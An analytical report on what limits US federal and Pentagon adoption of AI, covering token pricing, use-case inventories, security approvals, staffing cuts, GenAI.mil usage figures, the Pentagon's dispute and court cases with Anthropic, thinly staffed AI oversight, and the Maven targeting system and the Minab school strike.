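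The change matters most to agencies that want to hand whole tasks to AI agents. Under a flat fee, an agency paid the same however much its staff used the model. At the hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens, the hypothetical benefits agency would now pay $75,000 a year for assistants after OpenAI's discount and $750,000 for agents that read claims. It can afford either sum, but it has to estimate the amount in advance and find the money in its own budget, because OpenAI requires each agency to place and fund its own order. The analyst firms Gartner and Forrester both see risks in this kind of billing. Gartner warns that vendors do not make clear how they count and bill tokens. Forrester points out that a few heavy users can run up most of the bill, so a successful rollout can push an agency over budget. GSA sensibly advises agencies to set usage limits, though a low limit restricts use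 just as a shortage of compute would.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, expects agencies to be in a weak position when the discounts end. Staff get used to one assistant, and moving months of saved projects and habits elsewhere is a nuisance, so the agency pays what the vendor asks. Her argument depends on staff having come to rely on the tools, which may be true in many offices, but the evidence so far is anecdotal. The staggered renewals could provide better evidence, because ChatGPT and Claude users moved to metered prices in the autumn of 2026 while Gemini stayed at 47 cents. If use of the first two fell sharply and use of Gemini rose, that would mean agencies respond to price.

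Access was not perfectly equal either. Many agencies have contracts with only one or two large cloud companies, which limits the models they can reach, according to Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, in MeriTalk's *GSA Weighs Cost Model for USAi Platform in 2027* (2026). The Trump administration also ordered agencies to drop Anthropic's software after the company's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies had listed Claude 25 times in their latest declarations, mostly at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The government's decisions had interrupted those offices' access more than any vendor's had. By October GSA was signing a new agreement with Anthropic.

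USAi is in some ways a better test than the dollar deals, because GSA provided a secure environment as well as free access. MeriTalk (2026) reported that more than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 60 by the end of the year. Months after its launch, then, the platform had reached about 30% of the agencies GSA planned to serve. The delay may have come from GSA, whose staff had to bring each agency on board, or from the agencies themselves. Either way, the cause wasn't a lack of money or models. GSA began charging for the platform in September, according to FedScoop's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*.

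Lack of interest among staff doesn't seem to explain the slow start. The U.S. Digital Corps, a federal fellowship for young technologists, reports in *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi* that GSA employees wanted to improve their work with AI but ran into security, compliance and technical barriers. In a 2026 Thomson Reuters survey cited by FedScoop, 27% of government professionals admitted using AI tools that their organization had not approved.

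### What the agencies declared

The annual AI inventory is the main public record for comparing agencies. Each use case it lists is one declared application of AI, whatever its size. Agencies reported 710 use cases in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, according to an April 2026 Brookings study, which also sorted the agencies by number of employees.

| Agency size | Agencies reporting in 2025 | Average use cases, 2024 | Average use cases, 2025 | Share of 2025 total |
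|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over 15,000 staff) | 13 | 114 | 211 | 76% |
| Midsize (1,000–14,999) | 17 | 32 | 48 | 22% |
| Small (under 1,000) | 11 | 4 | 5 | 2% |

Five agencies declared over half of the 2025 use cases. According to Government Executive, HHS declared 447 and NASA 425, followed by the departments of Veterans Affairs (367), Energy (340) and Justice (314). Brookings concludes large agencies are scaling up faster, and suggests small ones may lack the capacity to experiment.

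The averages don't prove that small agencies are behind. If a large agency with 60,000 staff had the average 211 use cases, and a small one with 500 staff had the average 5, the large agency would have 3.5 use cases per thousand staff and the small one would have 10. This comparison favors the small agency, since a chatbot that serves 60,000 people needs only one entry, but it shows that the raw gap is weak evidence. A small agency with one narrow job may not have 200 different uses for AI.

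The stage of development is more informative. Where agencies reported a stage, nearly 60% of their use cases were still in a pilot or in pre-deployment, which covers development and purchase. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 3,611 entries in the official count. About half had therefore not reached even a pilot, apart from some that agencies had retired. Most of the unfinished projects seem to have been waiting for someone to build, buy or approve them, and a smaller number were in pilots. The bottleneck may therefore come before the pilot stage, earlier than the complaint that governments get stuck in pilots implies.

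Contractors worked on 72% of the deployed use cases where Brookings could tell who built them. Among projects not yet deployed, in-house and contracted work were about equal. Brookings suggests that agencies may have become better at building their own systems, so more of the newer projects are in-house, or that they may be able to build prototypes but need contractors to turn them into working systems. One year of data isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. More than half of the 2025 entries lack details of who developed them, so the split could look quite different with full records.

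### What a use-case count leaves out

The inventories were due on 22 December 2025, less than five months after the OpenAI deal and less than three months after xAI's. An earlier deadline of 4 November fell during a government shutdown, FedScoop reported. Few agencies could have ordered the new tools, obtained approval and put them to work in that time. The 2025 inventories therefore show federal AI use at about the time access became cheap, and the dollar deals explain little of the jump in that year's count.

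Even a later inventory would miss most of what staff do with an assistant. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office, lets each agency report 20 common uses collectively. They include writing first drafts, summarizing long reports and generating code, which is much of what people do with ChatGPT. An agency can report drafting with AI once, whether six people or 50,000 do it every day. High-impact uses, those that are the main basis for a consequential decision, always need their own entry.

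The guidance also excludes national security systems and most basic and applied research. The Department of Defense does not report at all. Brookings adds that the inventories omit AI used by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk led for its first four months in 2025.

Agencies also differ in what they include in their inventories. Brookings found that some listed statistical programming languages such as R, occasionally more than once, while others left them out. Two offices in the Department of Justice listed what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one classed it as high-impact. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had earlier recommended in its review of the civilian departments that 15 agencies correct or complete their inventories.

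NASA is the extreme case. It reported 18 use cases in 2024 and 420 a year later, according to OODA Loop's *Trump set off a surge of AI in the federal government*, and the final official count is 425. NASA is unlikely to have found twenty times as many uses for AI in a year. It acknowledges in its *AI Inventory* that many of the activities it submitted were still in formulation or development.

One agency's habits can change the national figure. The official count rose by 105%, from 1,757 to 3,611, and NASA accounted for more than a fifth of the increase. Without NASA, the rise would have been 83%. Brookings reports 69% growth for the same year because it starts from a higher 2024 total, about 2,130 judging by its percentages. On that base, NASA accounted for more than a quarter of the growth, and the rise without it was about 51%. Federal use of AI almost certainly grew in 2025, but the estimated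 rate depends on which of these figures one uses.

### Approval, forms and budgets

Several federal rules delay agencies' use of AI after they buy it. Nearly all of these rules apply to every civilian agency, so they explain low use across the government better than they explain differences between agencies. They still burden small agencies more, because an agency with three security officers has to produce much the same paperwork as HHS.

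FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud products, reviews each service once, up front, based on a large package of documents. GSA requires every cloud provider on its list to have FedRAMP authorization or be in the process of getting it. A product without it can be unavailable to agencies even at a price of 47 cents. GSA is trying to speed up authorization with a redesign called FedRAMP 20x, which, among other changes, no longer requires vendors to find an agency to sponsor their application.

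The agency then issues its own authorization to operate, based on a security assessment at one point in time. A major change typically requires a new assessment, which suited software that changed every few years. Vendors now replace frontier models every few months, so a cautious security office could spend much of a system's life reassessing it, while a less cautious one could accept the new version with a note in the file. GSA encourages agencies to reuse each other's approvals, but this saves work only where the second agency trusts the first.

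The Paperwork Reduction Act, which Congress passed to protect the public from pointless forms, affects a later step. It requires agencies to get OMB's approval, after public notice and comment, for some surveys and forms. Approval takes six to nine months. The act doesn't stop staff from using an assistant, but it gets in the way when an agency wants to ask claimants whether letters drafted with AI are clear, or to redesign a claim form so that an agent can read it. By the time an agency gets permission to survey people about one model, the vendor may have replaced it with a newer one.

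Budgets take the longest. Agencies start planning a fiscal year about 18 months before it begins, so planning for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, started around April 2025. That was four months before agencies could buy ChatGPT for a dollar and about a year and a half before OpenAI switched to charging by the token. Anthropic's new prices arrived nearly four weeks into the fiscal year. No finance officer could have budgeted accurately for these changes. Natalie Buda Smith, director of digital strategy at the Library of Congress, describes AI as closer to a utility than a capital investment. Agencies do pay electricity bills they can't predict exactly, but they can base their estimates on decades of past bills.

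Congress created the Technology Modernization Fund in 2017 partly to get around this problem. GSA and OMB run it, and agencies can apply for money outside the usual budget cycle. With $250 million authorized at the start and another $1 billion in 2021, it has paid for more than 60 projects at 34 agencies. A call for AI proposals about two years before the Brookings study led to $51 million in awards, including $18.2 million for the State Department to use generative AI in diplomacy. Agencies complain that the application is laborious, and they generally have to repay the money out of later savings or appropriations, which discourages the experiments whose savings are hardest to predict. The fund also lost its authorization for two months before Congress renewed it, so agencies could not rely on this money either.

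Brookings estimates the time lost to only one of these rules, the Paperwork Reduction Act. The complaints about FedRAMP, authorizations to operate and procurement rules come from comments sent to the White House when it asked which regulations hinder AI, and people who answer that kind of question usually have a grievance. The rules probably do slow agencies' use of AI, and better model access would not fix that. But nobody has shown that agencies would use far more AI without them.

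### Engineers hired and engineers dismissed

Between January 2016 and March 2026 the federal government advertised more than 56,000 technical jobs, and about 1,600 of the advertisements, just under 3%, mentioned AI skills. The share rose from zero in 2016 to about 8% in 2024, after President Biden ordered a hiring surge. Agencies seemed keen to hire these people quickly, since a third of the AI advertisements used a faster hiring route, compared with 17% of the other technical ones.

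Job listings are an imperfect measure of hiring, because a listing may not lead to a hire or may fill several posts. Titles are also an imperfect guide to skills, since an engineer hired through a "data scientist" listing may know more about language models than one whose job title mentions AI. Brookings found the listings by searching for keywords compiled with help from a language model, so the exact share depends on which keywords were included. The direction of the trend is fairly reliable, and it reversed in 2025. Agencies posted 318 AI listings in 2024, and about 160 for full-time roles requiring AI expertise from the start of 2025 to March 2026.

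Resignations and mass firings in 2025 shrank the federal workforce by about 250,000 people, according to Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026). Probationary employees were the easiest to dismiss, and probation can last up to three years. About a quarter of all AI job listings since 2016 dated from 2024 or later, so many of the newest AI staff were still on probation when the cuts began. Nobody has counted how many AI specialists left. GSA also closed 18F, its in-house digital team, and the White House turned the US Digital Service into the home of DOGE.

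Brookings argues that the cuts also changed how the remaining staff saw AI. DOGE presented it as a way to run the government with fewer people. An employee who believes that has good reason to approve pilots slowly, and can wait for a two-year appointee to leave. The argument is plausible and comes from someone who interviewed 11 current and former technologists at eight agencies, but few officials would admit to such motives. It also has to fit with a rise of at least half in reported use cases that same year, even without NASA. Perhaps the effect of the staff losses will appear later, when the projects now in development need someone to finish them.

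The administration has tried to rehire. Its US Tech Force recruits engineers from industry for two years at a time, and by mid-November 2026 it had 500, roughly half the initial goal, according to a FedScoop headline. Pay is part of the difficulty, though federal technical salaries reach almost $190,000. The lack of promotions troubled Brookings' interviewees more. Technologists who want to advance often have to change agencies or leave government.

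Staff shortages do not always reduce the use of AI. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop, where a person checks what an AI system does, had become "untenable" because the department no longer had the staff or contract support. His alternative, according to Will (2026) in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, is for the tools to do the work and report back. Rojas said an agent should have as few privileges as possible, and that the department should run it without a person only on well-analysed networks that it monitors continuously. At the same event, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection wanted to keep humans in the loop.

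Rojas was talking about IT security, where an agent's mistake may be quick to spot and reverse. The same reasoning would be alarming in a benefits office. An agency with too few people to check the AI's work can either limit its use of AI or check less, and if it checks less, its use figures will look excellent. More than 85% of the high-impact systems that agencies had deployed in 2025 lacked some of the required information about safeguards, such as testing or an appeal process. Agencies had until April 2026 to put the safeguards in place, so some of the missing information was for safeguards they were still working on, but the systems were already running.

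The Library of Congress is a clearer example of a shortage that limits use. Its staff propose more AI experiments than its digital team can support, Buda Smith told the same conference. Cheaper models would not help there, but adding a person to the digital team would.

### Why agencies differ

Some of the variation comes from what agencies do. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals, 45% of use cases concern health and medical services. More than half of the Justice Department's use cases support law enforcement. NASA has engineers, satellites and a lot of data. The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, reported only about 33 uses, half of them in delivering services and processing benefits. It is a huge organization with a few very large tasks, so one good tool for reading disability files could matter more than 300 of NASA's projects.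 An agency's mission therefore largely explains how many entries it has, but does little to explain how far it has got with them.

Data sensitivity can't be the main reason why some agencies report so little AI use, because the agencies that hold the most medical records report some of the most use cases. HHS and Veterans Affairs together declared over a fifth of all federal use cases, and 215 of the 367 at Veterans Affairs were high-impact. Sensitive data may still slow each project, and may steer an agency towards particular tools. In GAO's *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (2026), a panel of experts warns that AI may expose personal information contained in raw data. The National Nuclear Security Administration, for instance, restricts itself to certain models so that it knows what to expect from them.

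Support from leaders may also matter. Technologists who turned pilots into working systems told Brookings that a supervisor had explicitly given them room to experiment, and that White House directives gave them cover. Anil Chaudhry, the Transportation Department's senior AI adviser, has publicly assured career staff that they will not get in trouble for taking an educated risk. These accounts come from people whose projects succeeded, and nobody seems to have asked whether people whose projects failed had equally supportive supervisors. Still, orders from above are the one factor that changed suddenly. In April 2025 the White House budget office told every agency to deploy AI and promised to drop "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions", and agencies started hundreds of projects over the following year, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

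Reported AI projects surged within months of the order, which suggests that agencies had been able to do more all along and had lacked the will. But the order also loosened rules, and OMB clarified what agencies had to report, so pressure from the order was only one of at least three causes. About half of the projects in the new total had not reached a pilot. An order can evidently get agencies to start projects, but it is less clear that it gets them to finish.

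Reporting habits explain much of the gap between agencies. Given NASA's example, it would be rash to treat a difference between 48 and 211 as a difference in capacity. Comparing the same agency over time is safer. Comparing stages of development is also safer, because an agency that lists every experiment will also show how few of them reach regular use.

The evidence is better on the narrower question of price. Nearly free licences made the tools available to millions of people but led to at most about a million known ChatGPT users. The platform that was both free and secure reached only a minority of agencies in its first months. Staff who wanted AI were held up by approvals or went around them, and at the Library of Congress they waited for support. Organizational capacity looks like the binding limit on the use of office assistants in the civilian government, though the size of the shortfall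 is unknown. The switch to metered pricing may soon help measure it, because an agency that pays for tokens is billed for what it uses.

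## What limits a military with money and orders to adopt? The Pentagon

The US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, accounts for most of the federal government's AI contracts. In January 2026 its secretary, Pete Hegseth, told it to become an "AI first" fighting force. Its staff adopted chat assistants very quickly, but security approvals, budget rules, a dispute with a supplier and a shortage of people to check the systems slowed work that needs more than a chat assistant.

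### Counting the users of GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is a website where service members, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial frontier models for office work. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and all five of the department's services have since made it their preferred general AI system. Officials and reporters have published several user figures, which do not all measure the same thing.

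| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About 80,000 | People in the department using any generative AI |
| Mid-June 2026 | 1.5 million | "Daily users" in one report, users in another |
| Early July 2026 | Almost 1.7 million | Users |
| 22 September 2026 | 1.7 million | People who have used GenAI.mil |
| 22 September 2026 | About 500,000 | People who seem to use generative AI nearly every day |
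| 24 September 2026 | Over 2 million | Users in one week |

The figure of 80,000 users comes from James Mazol, a senior research official at the Pentagon. According to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026), he was describing the start of the second Trump administration, when staff relied on models that the Air Force Research Laboratory and other in-house teams had built. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) gives the same number for the launch in December, eleven months later, and describes the 1.5 million as daily users. If Mazol is right that only half a million people used AI almost daily in September, 1.5 million cannot have done so in June. The 1.5 million probably included everyone who had logged in at least once.

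Graham's (2026) figure of over 2 million users in one week, from *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, is harder to reconcile with Mazol's total of 1.7 million, because a platform can't have more users in a week than it has had altogether. Mazol's total may have been out of date, since Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, had reported nearly the same number in early July. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined the platform on 31 August and could have attracted several hundred thousand new users. The weekly figure may also count people twice if they tried two of the models.

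The most informative figure is Mazol's estimate of 500,000 heavy users, which is about one in six of the department's 3 million people and six times as many as used any generative AI at the start of 2025. Some may use the platform because they have to. One official told DefenseScoop, a trade news outlet, that staff could not bring in work unless they had run it through AI at least once. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has also encouraged staff to use the platform, and officials have boasted of drafting reports to Congress with it, according to Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*.

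The order and the access arrived almost together, so the rapid rise in use that followed is weak evidence that the department had simply lacked the will. Before December 2025 most staff had no frontier model on an approved network, so nobody can say how much they would have used one without pressure from above. At the Pentagon, one office also secured a single platform and opened it to 3 million people, while each civilian agency had to place its own order and approve its own tools. That central office is a form of organizational capacity, and it probably explains part of the speed.

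### Impact Levels and the wait for ChatGPT

The Pentagon sorts cloud services by Impact Level, a scale of how sensitive the data they hold may be.

| Impact Level | Data the service may hold |
|---|---|
| 2 | Public and other low-risk information |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as personnel records |
| 5 | More sensitive controlled information, and unclassified national security systems |
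| 6 | Information classified as secret |

Secret work takes place on a network called SIPR, and top-secret work on another called JWICS. Both are closed to the public internet, so a vendor can't serve them from its ordinary commercial cloud. The vendor has to install the model on machines inside an approved environment and repeat the work when a new version comes out.

Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok are cleared for Impact Level 5 on GenAI.mil, so a logistics officer can give them a sensitive supply plan but not a secret one. Mazol said in September that the department would extend frontier models to the classified networks SIPR and JWICS and to special access programmes, which restrict information further. By then, some classified systems already used commercial models through separate suppliers and installations.

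Clearance can take months even when the Pentagon wants the product. Officials promised in December 2025 that ChatGPT would soon join the platform, along with Grok and Anthropic's Claude, and the Pentagon announced the addition on 9 February 2026. In mid-June OpenAI expected ChatGPT to arrive in early July (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*). It arrived on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, attributes the wait to months of security testing. It is unclear how much of that time was spent on testing and how much on waiting for a tester or a signature.

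A shortage of compute or an unwilling seller probably did not cause the delay, because OpenAI was already serving the public at enormous scale and wanted the work. The limit was the approval process, which is part of bureaucratic capacity. Slow approval is not necessarily bad, since a platform that collects sensitive information from millions of defence staff is an obvious target for spies. The delay also did less harm than its length suggests, because staff could use Gemini throughout.

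The product that arrived was mainly a chat assistant. It offered chat, files, projects and custom versions for repeated jobs such as travel forms, with more features to follow (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). An official who pays for Claude privately said that 20 minutes of work at home matched four hours on government systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The official complained that GenAI.mil had no interface for other software to call, could not run inside an email inbox and did not let staff build agents.

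That is one anonymous official's estimate, and the last complaint seems inconsistent with other reports. The department said in April that staff had created 100,000 agents on the platform, and in July its trainers were teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build them. Perhaps the official had different permissions, or the department counts any saved assistant with its own instructions as an "agent", even if it cannot act in other systems. Either way, the official had frontier models at work, but they were not connected to the rest of the job.

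### Operations money and the Iran war

A large budget does not guarantee that a command can buy software with it. Military commands buy most of their AI software with money from operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training, repairs and flying hours (Lackey, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*). Congress created a separate appropriation for software, but it remains a limited pilot. When an emergency drains the operations accounts, commands have to fund both planning tools and fuel from what is left.

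The United States began its war on Iran on 28 February 2026. By May the Pentagon's acting comptroller put the cost at $29 billion and acknowledged the figure was incomplete. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later estimated $34–42 billion. The head of the Navy said his budget had not been prepared for the war and the Navy was cutting exercises, flight hours and recruit training. Budget pressure normally comes in September, at the end of the fiscal year, but this time it came months early.

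In the first week of June the president signed an executive order and a national security memorandum that called for faster AI adoption. On 24 June he asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money, of which $67.1 billion was for defence. The request included $17.3 billion for operating costs and $21 billion for munitions, but no dedicated sum for AI software. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", without details. Parts of the Pentagon's 2027 modernization plan also depended on about $350 billion from a further spending bill, which senior Republicans in Congress considered unlikely.

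Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to military commands, and the article discloses that the company would gain from the spending it recommends. That interest does not undermine the budget figures, which come from officials and independent analysts. The evidence that the squeeze affected AI is weaker, because Lackey does not name a command that cancelled a purchase or estimate how much software went unbought. GenAI.mil kept gaining users that summer, which suggests that the squeeze did little to the central platform, though it may have hurt specialized tools that individual commands buy. The $17.3 billion for operations could also ease the pressure on software without a separate budget line, if commanders chose to spend it that way.

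If Lackey is right, the limit was financial capacity. A wealthier department would have the same problem if it paid for software from the account that funds unexpected wars.

### Has the limit moved to compute?

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference on 22 September that AI "is getting put into everything" and that the lack of computing capacity was frightening. Stanley said the whole industry shared the problem and that it would be "difficult for us to overcome". Stanley wanted the department to choose models of the right size for each job, to reduce the cost of inference.

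The figures from the invented benefits agency help show when this worry would become a binding limit. Suppose the 500,000 heavy users each gave a model six tasks a day, as that agency's users did, for 250 working days a year, again at $2 per million tokens. The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate of how much a rack of 72 Nvidia chips can process, and assumes the work is spread over an eight-hour day.

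| Kind of use | Tokens per task | Tokens a day | Cost a year | Racks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 20,000 | 60 billion | $30 million | Less than 1 |
| Agent reading a file | 200,000 | 600 billion | $300 million | About 6 |
| Agent as hungry as a programming agent | 24 million | 72 trillion | $36 billion | About 750 |

The first row would be a negligible expense for the department. The last row would cost twice what the White House requested for the war's operating costs and would occupy 54,000 chips, over half of a typical frontier cluster. Longer inputs would also slow the chips down, so the real number of chips would be higher. Few military tasks resemble repairing a large software project, but Meta's usage already falls between the second and third rows. Its employees each use over 20 million tokens a day. At that rate, half a million heavy users would need 10 trillion tokens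 a day, which would take about 100 racks.

Stanley's warning is reasonable as a forecast but has less support as a description of September 2026. Stanley spoke of challenges on the horizon, and the official who preferred Claude at home complained of missing connections but didn't mention quotas or slow answers. For unclassified office work, the limit was probably still organization rather than compute. Compute would become the limit if the department gave its staff the agents they are asking for. This may happen sooner on the secret and top-secret networks, because the department can't rent spare commercial capacity there at short notice.

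Stanley's remedy also requires people to test whether a small model is good enough for a travel form or an intelligence summary, and then to persuade users to accept it when a stronger one is easily available.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Claude was already in classified military systems when the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over how the military could use it. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth directed the department to include an "any lawful use" provision in its AI contracts.

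The disagreement became a breach within days, according to the court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and demanded agreement by 27 February. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On the 27th President Trump and Hegseth called the company a supply-chain risk and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that they also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March.

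Michael's memorandum for the department gave reasons other than the usual supply-chain concern that a hostile supplier might hide a flaw in its product. It cited Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses, its ability to alter the model's safeguards and weights, and an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about a sensitive operation. Press reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael thought the query raised the concern that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and told the court that it had no remote "kill switch".

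#### Removing Claude

On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, which meant by 2 September. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven, the military's main system for finding targets and managing operations, had switched months earlier.

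The removal took longer than six months even with a direct order and the full attention of senior officials. Staff had to find each place where a contractor's software used Claude, install a replacement on a classified network and check that the system still worked. Michael conceded that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on any single model. Michael also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster, but as the official who had led the break, Michael had good reason to describe the change favorably.

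The dispute ended the plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil, but use of the platform grew anyway, because one frontier model could replace another for general office work. The dispute instead disrupted classified systems that engineers had built around a single supplier, and staff had to rebuild them during a war.

#### Two courts and two laws

The government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so two courts heard the case. The district court in California reviewed the designation under section 3252 of the military code, which defines supply-chain risk more narrowly than the other law. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

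| Date (2026) | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California | Sides with Anthropic in a preliminary ruling |
| April | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the designation while the case continues |
| 27 August | California | Sets aside the section 3252 designation |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the 2018 Act designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

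In April the D.C. Circuit weighed limited financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In August the California judge, Rita Lin, called the government's record for its actions "slim". The D.C. Circuit said in September that it did not dispute the California court's reading of the narrower law, so the rulings conflict less than their results suggest.

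The judges in Washington disagreed over the word "manipulate". Under the 2018 Act, a supply-chain risk includes the possibility that someone manipulates a product to deny its function. The majority held that motive is irrelevant, so a company that trains restrictions into its model can create such a risk even with good intentions. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", limited "manipulate" to deceptive and subversive acts, which would exclude openly enforcing a contract term. She also pointed out that any replacement supplier would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

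Anthropic argued that it could not interfere with a deployed model. The majority answered that the department needs new versions and "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Anthropic decides how each new version behaves. This fairly describes how governments depend on frontier suppliers, whether or not the legal conclusion is right.

Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The designation under the 2018 Act remains in force, and the case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Morse expected the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a thin basis for a forecast (*The D.C.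 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

The Pentagon lost access because Anthropic would not sell the model for some uses and the Pentagon would not buy it without them. None of the usual shortages was the cause, since the Pentagon could afford the model and engineers had already installed it. Either side could have restored access by changing its mind. The export-control order of June 2026 was different because the US government cut off other people's access rather than its own.

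### An oversight office with three of its ten posts filled

The Pentagon has given people AI much faster than it has hired people to check it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-107837, 14 October 2026) examined Responsible AI, the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The Responsible AI Division, which is in charge of this approach, is meant to build trust through testing and monitoring and to remove needless policy barriers, so its work should speed adoption as well as restrain it.

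A 2023 memo authorized ten posts for the division, including one for an ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others during a restructuring, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). In August 2025 the department had moved the whole AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, down a level, so that its head reported to the under secretary for research instead of the deputy secretary. DefenseScoop reported that experienced staff had already been leaving in the months before.

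The council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because officials had other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials in four parts of the department told GAO they had problems during that time that collaboration could have helped with. The council still has no charter, and GAO thinks it could lapse again. By April 2026 the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for Responsible AI.

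GAO also asked ten parts of the department, including the armed services, about one AI use case each. Seven said they would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether they would. Four had not identified operational risks. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Marine Corps said the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on its classified systems, and the Air Force said suppliers' models were opaque. GAO warns against treating the ten cases as representative of the whole department. The survey dates from the summer of 2025, before GenAI.mil launched.

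The department reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026, and officials told GAO that the true number was probably higher. NASA reported more, but such counts measure use as poorly here as in the civilian agencies, because a single entry could cover a platform with over a million users.

GAO had earlier found that the department had not fully defined or identified its AI workforce, and in 2024 the department replied that it would need more money to do so. It is also one of four agencies that told GAO they were not prepared to collect lessons from their AI purchases, because their policies did not require it. The department will find it hard to correct its mistakes without knowing which of its people work on AI or which contract terms have caused trouble.

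But these shortages did not keep use low. The number of users rose about twentyfold while two-thirds of the oversight office's posts were vacant. Filling the seven vacant posts would probably have made use safer, and perhaps better, without increasing it much. Hegseth's strategy even redefined Responsible AI to include using models free of suppliers' restrictions on lawful military work.

### Maven and the school at Minab

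Maven, which began as a tool for analysing drone video, shows why the difference between using AI and using it well matters. Horowitz expected it to be easy to adopt, and its uptake has proved him right. According to a September headline by Harper, more than 100,000 people use the Maven Smart System, which Palantir now supplies.

In the war on Iran, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly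 ran Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web.

The three suspected causes are different failures, though all could apply to the same strike. Outdated intelligence can kill without any AI, as it did in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA, relying partly on old maps, picked the wrong building. If Minab was a similar mistake, Maven may only have passed on a bad entry faster. Ignored warnings would mean that someone had the right information and commanders did not act on it. Over-reliance would mean that people approved what the software showed them without checking it.

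A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If an analyst needed half an hour to confirm that a building was still what its file described, checking them all would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. The US military can find that many analysts, but they would also need recent imagery, the habit of doubting the system and the authority to stop a strike. Planners may have checked many of the targets before the war began. If so, the pace of the first day is little evidence of how carefully anyone looked, though early checks can go out of date.

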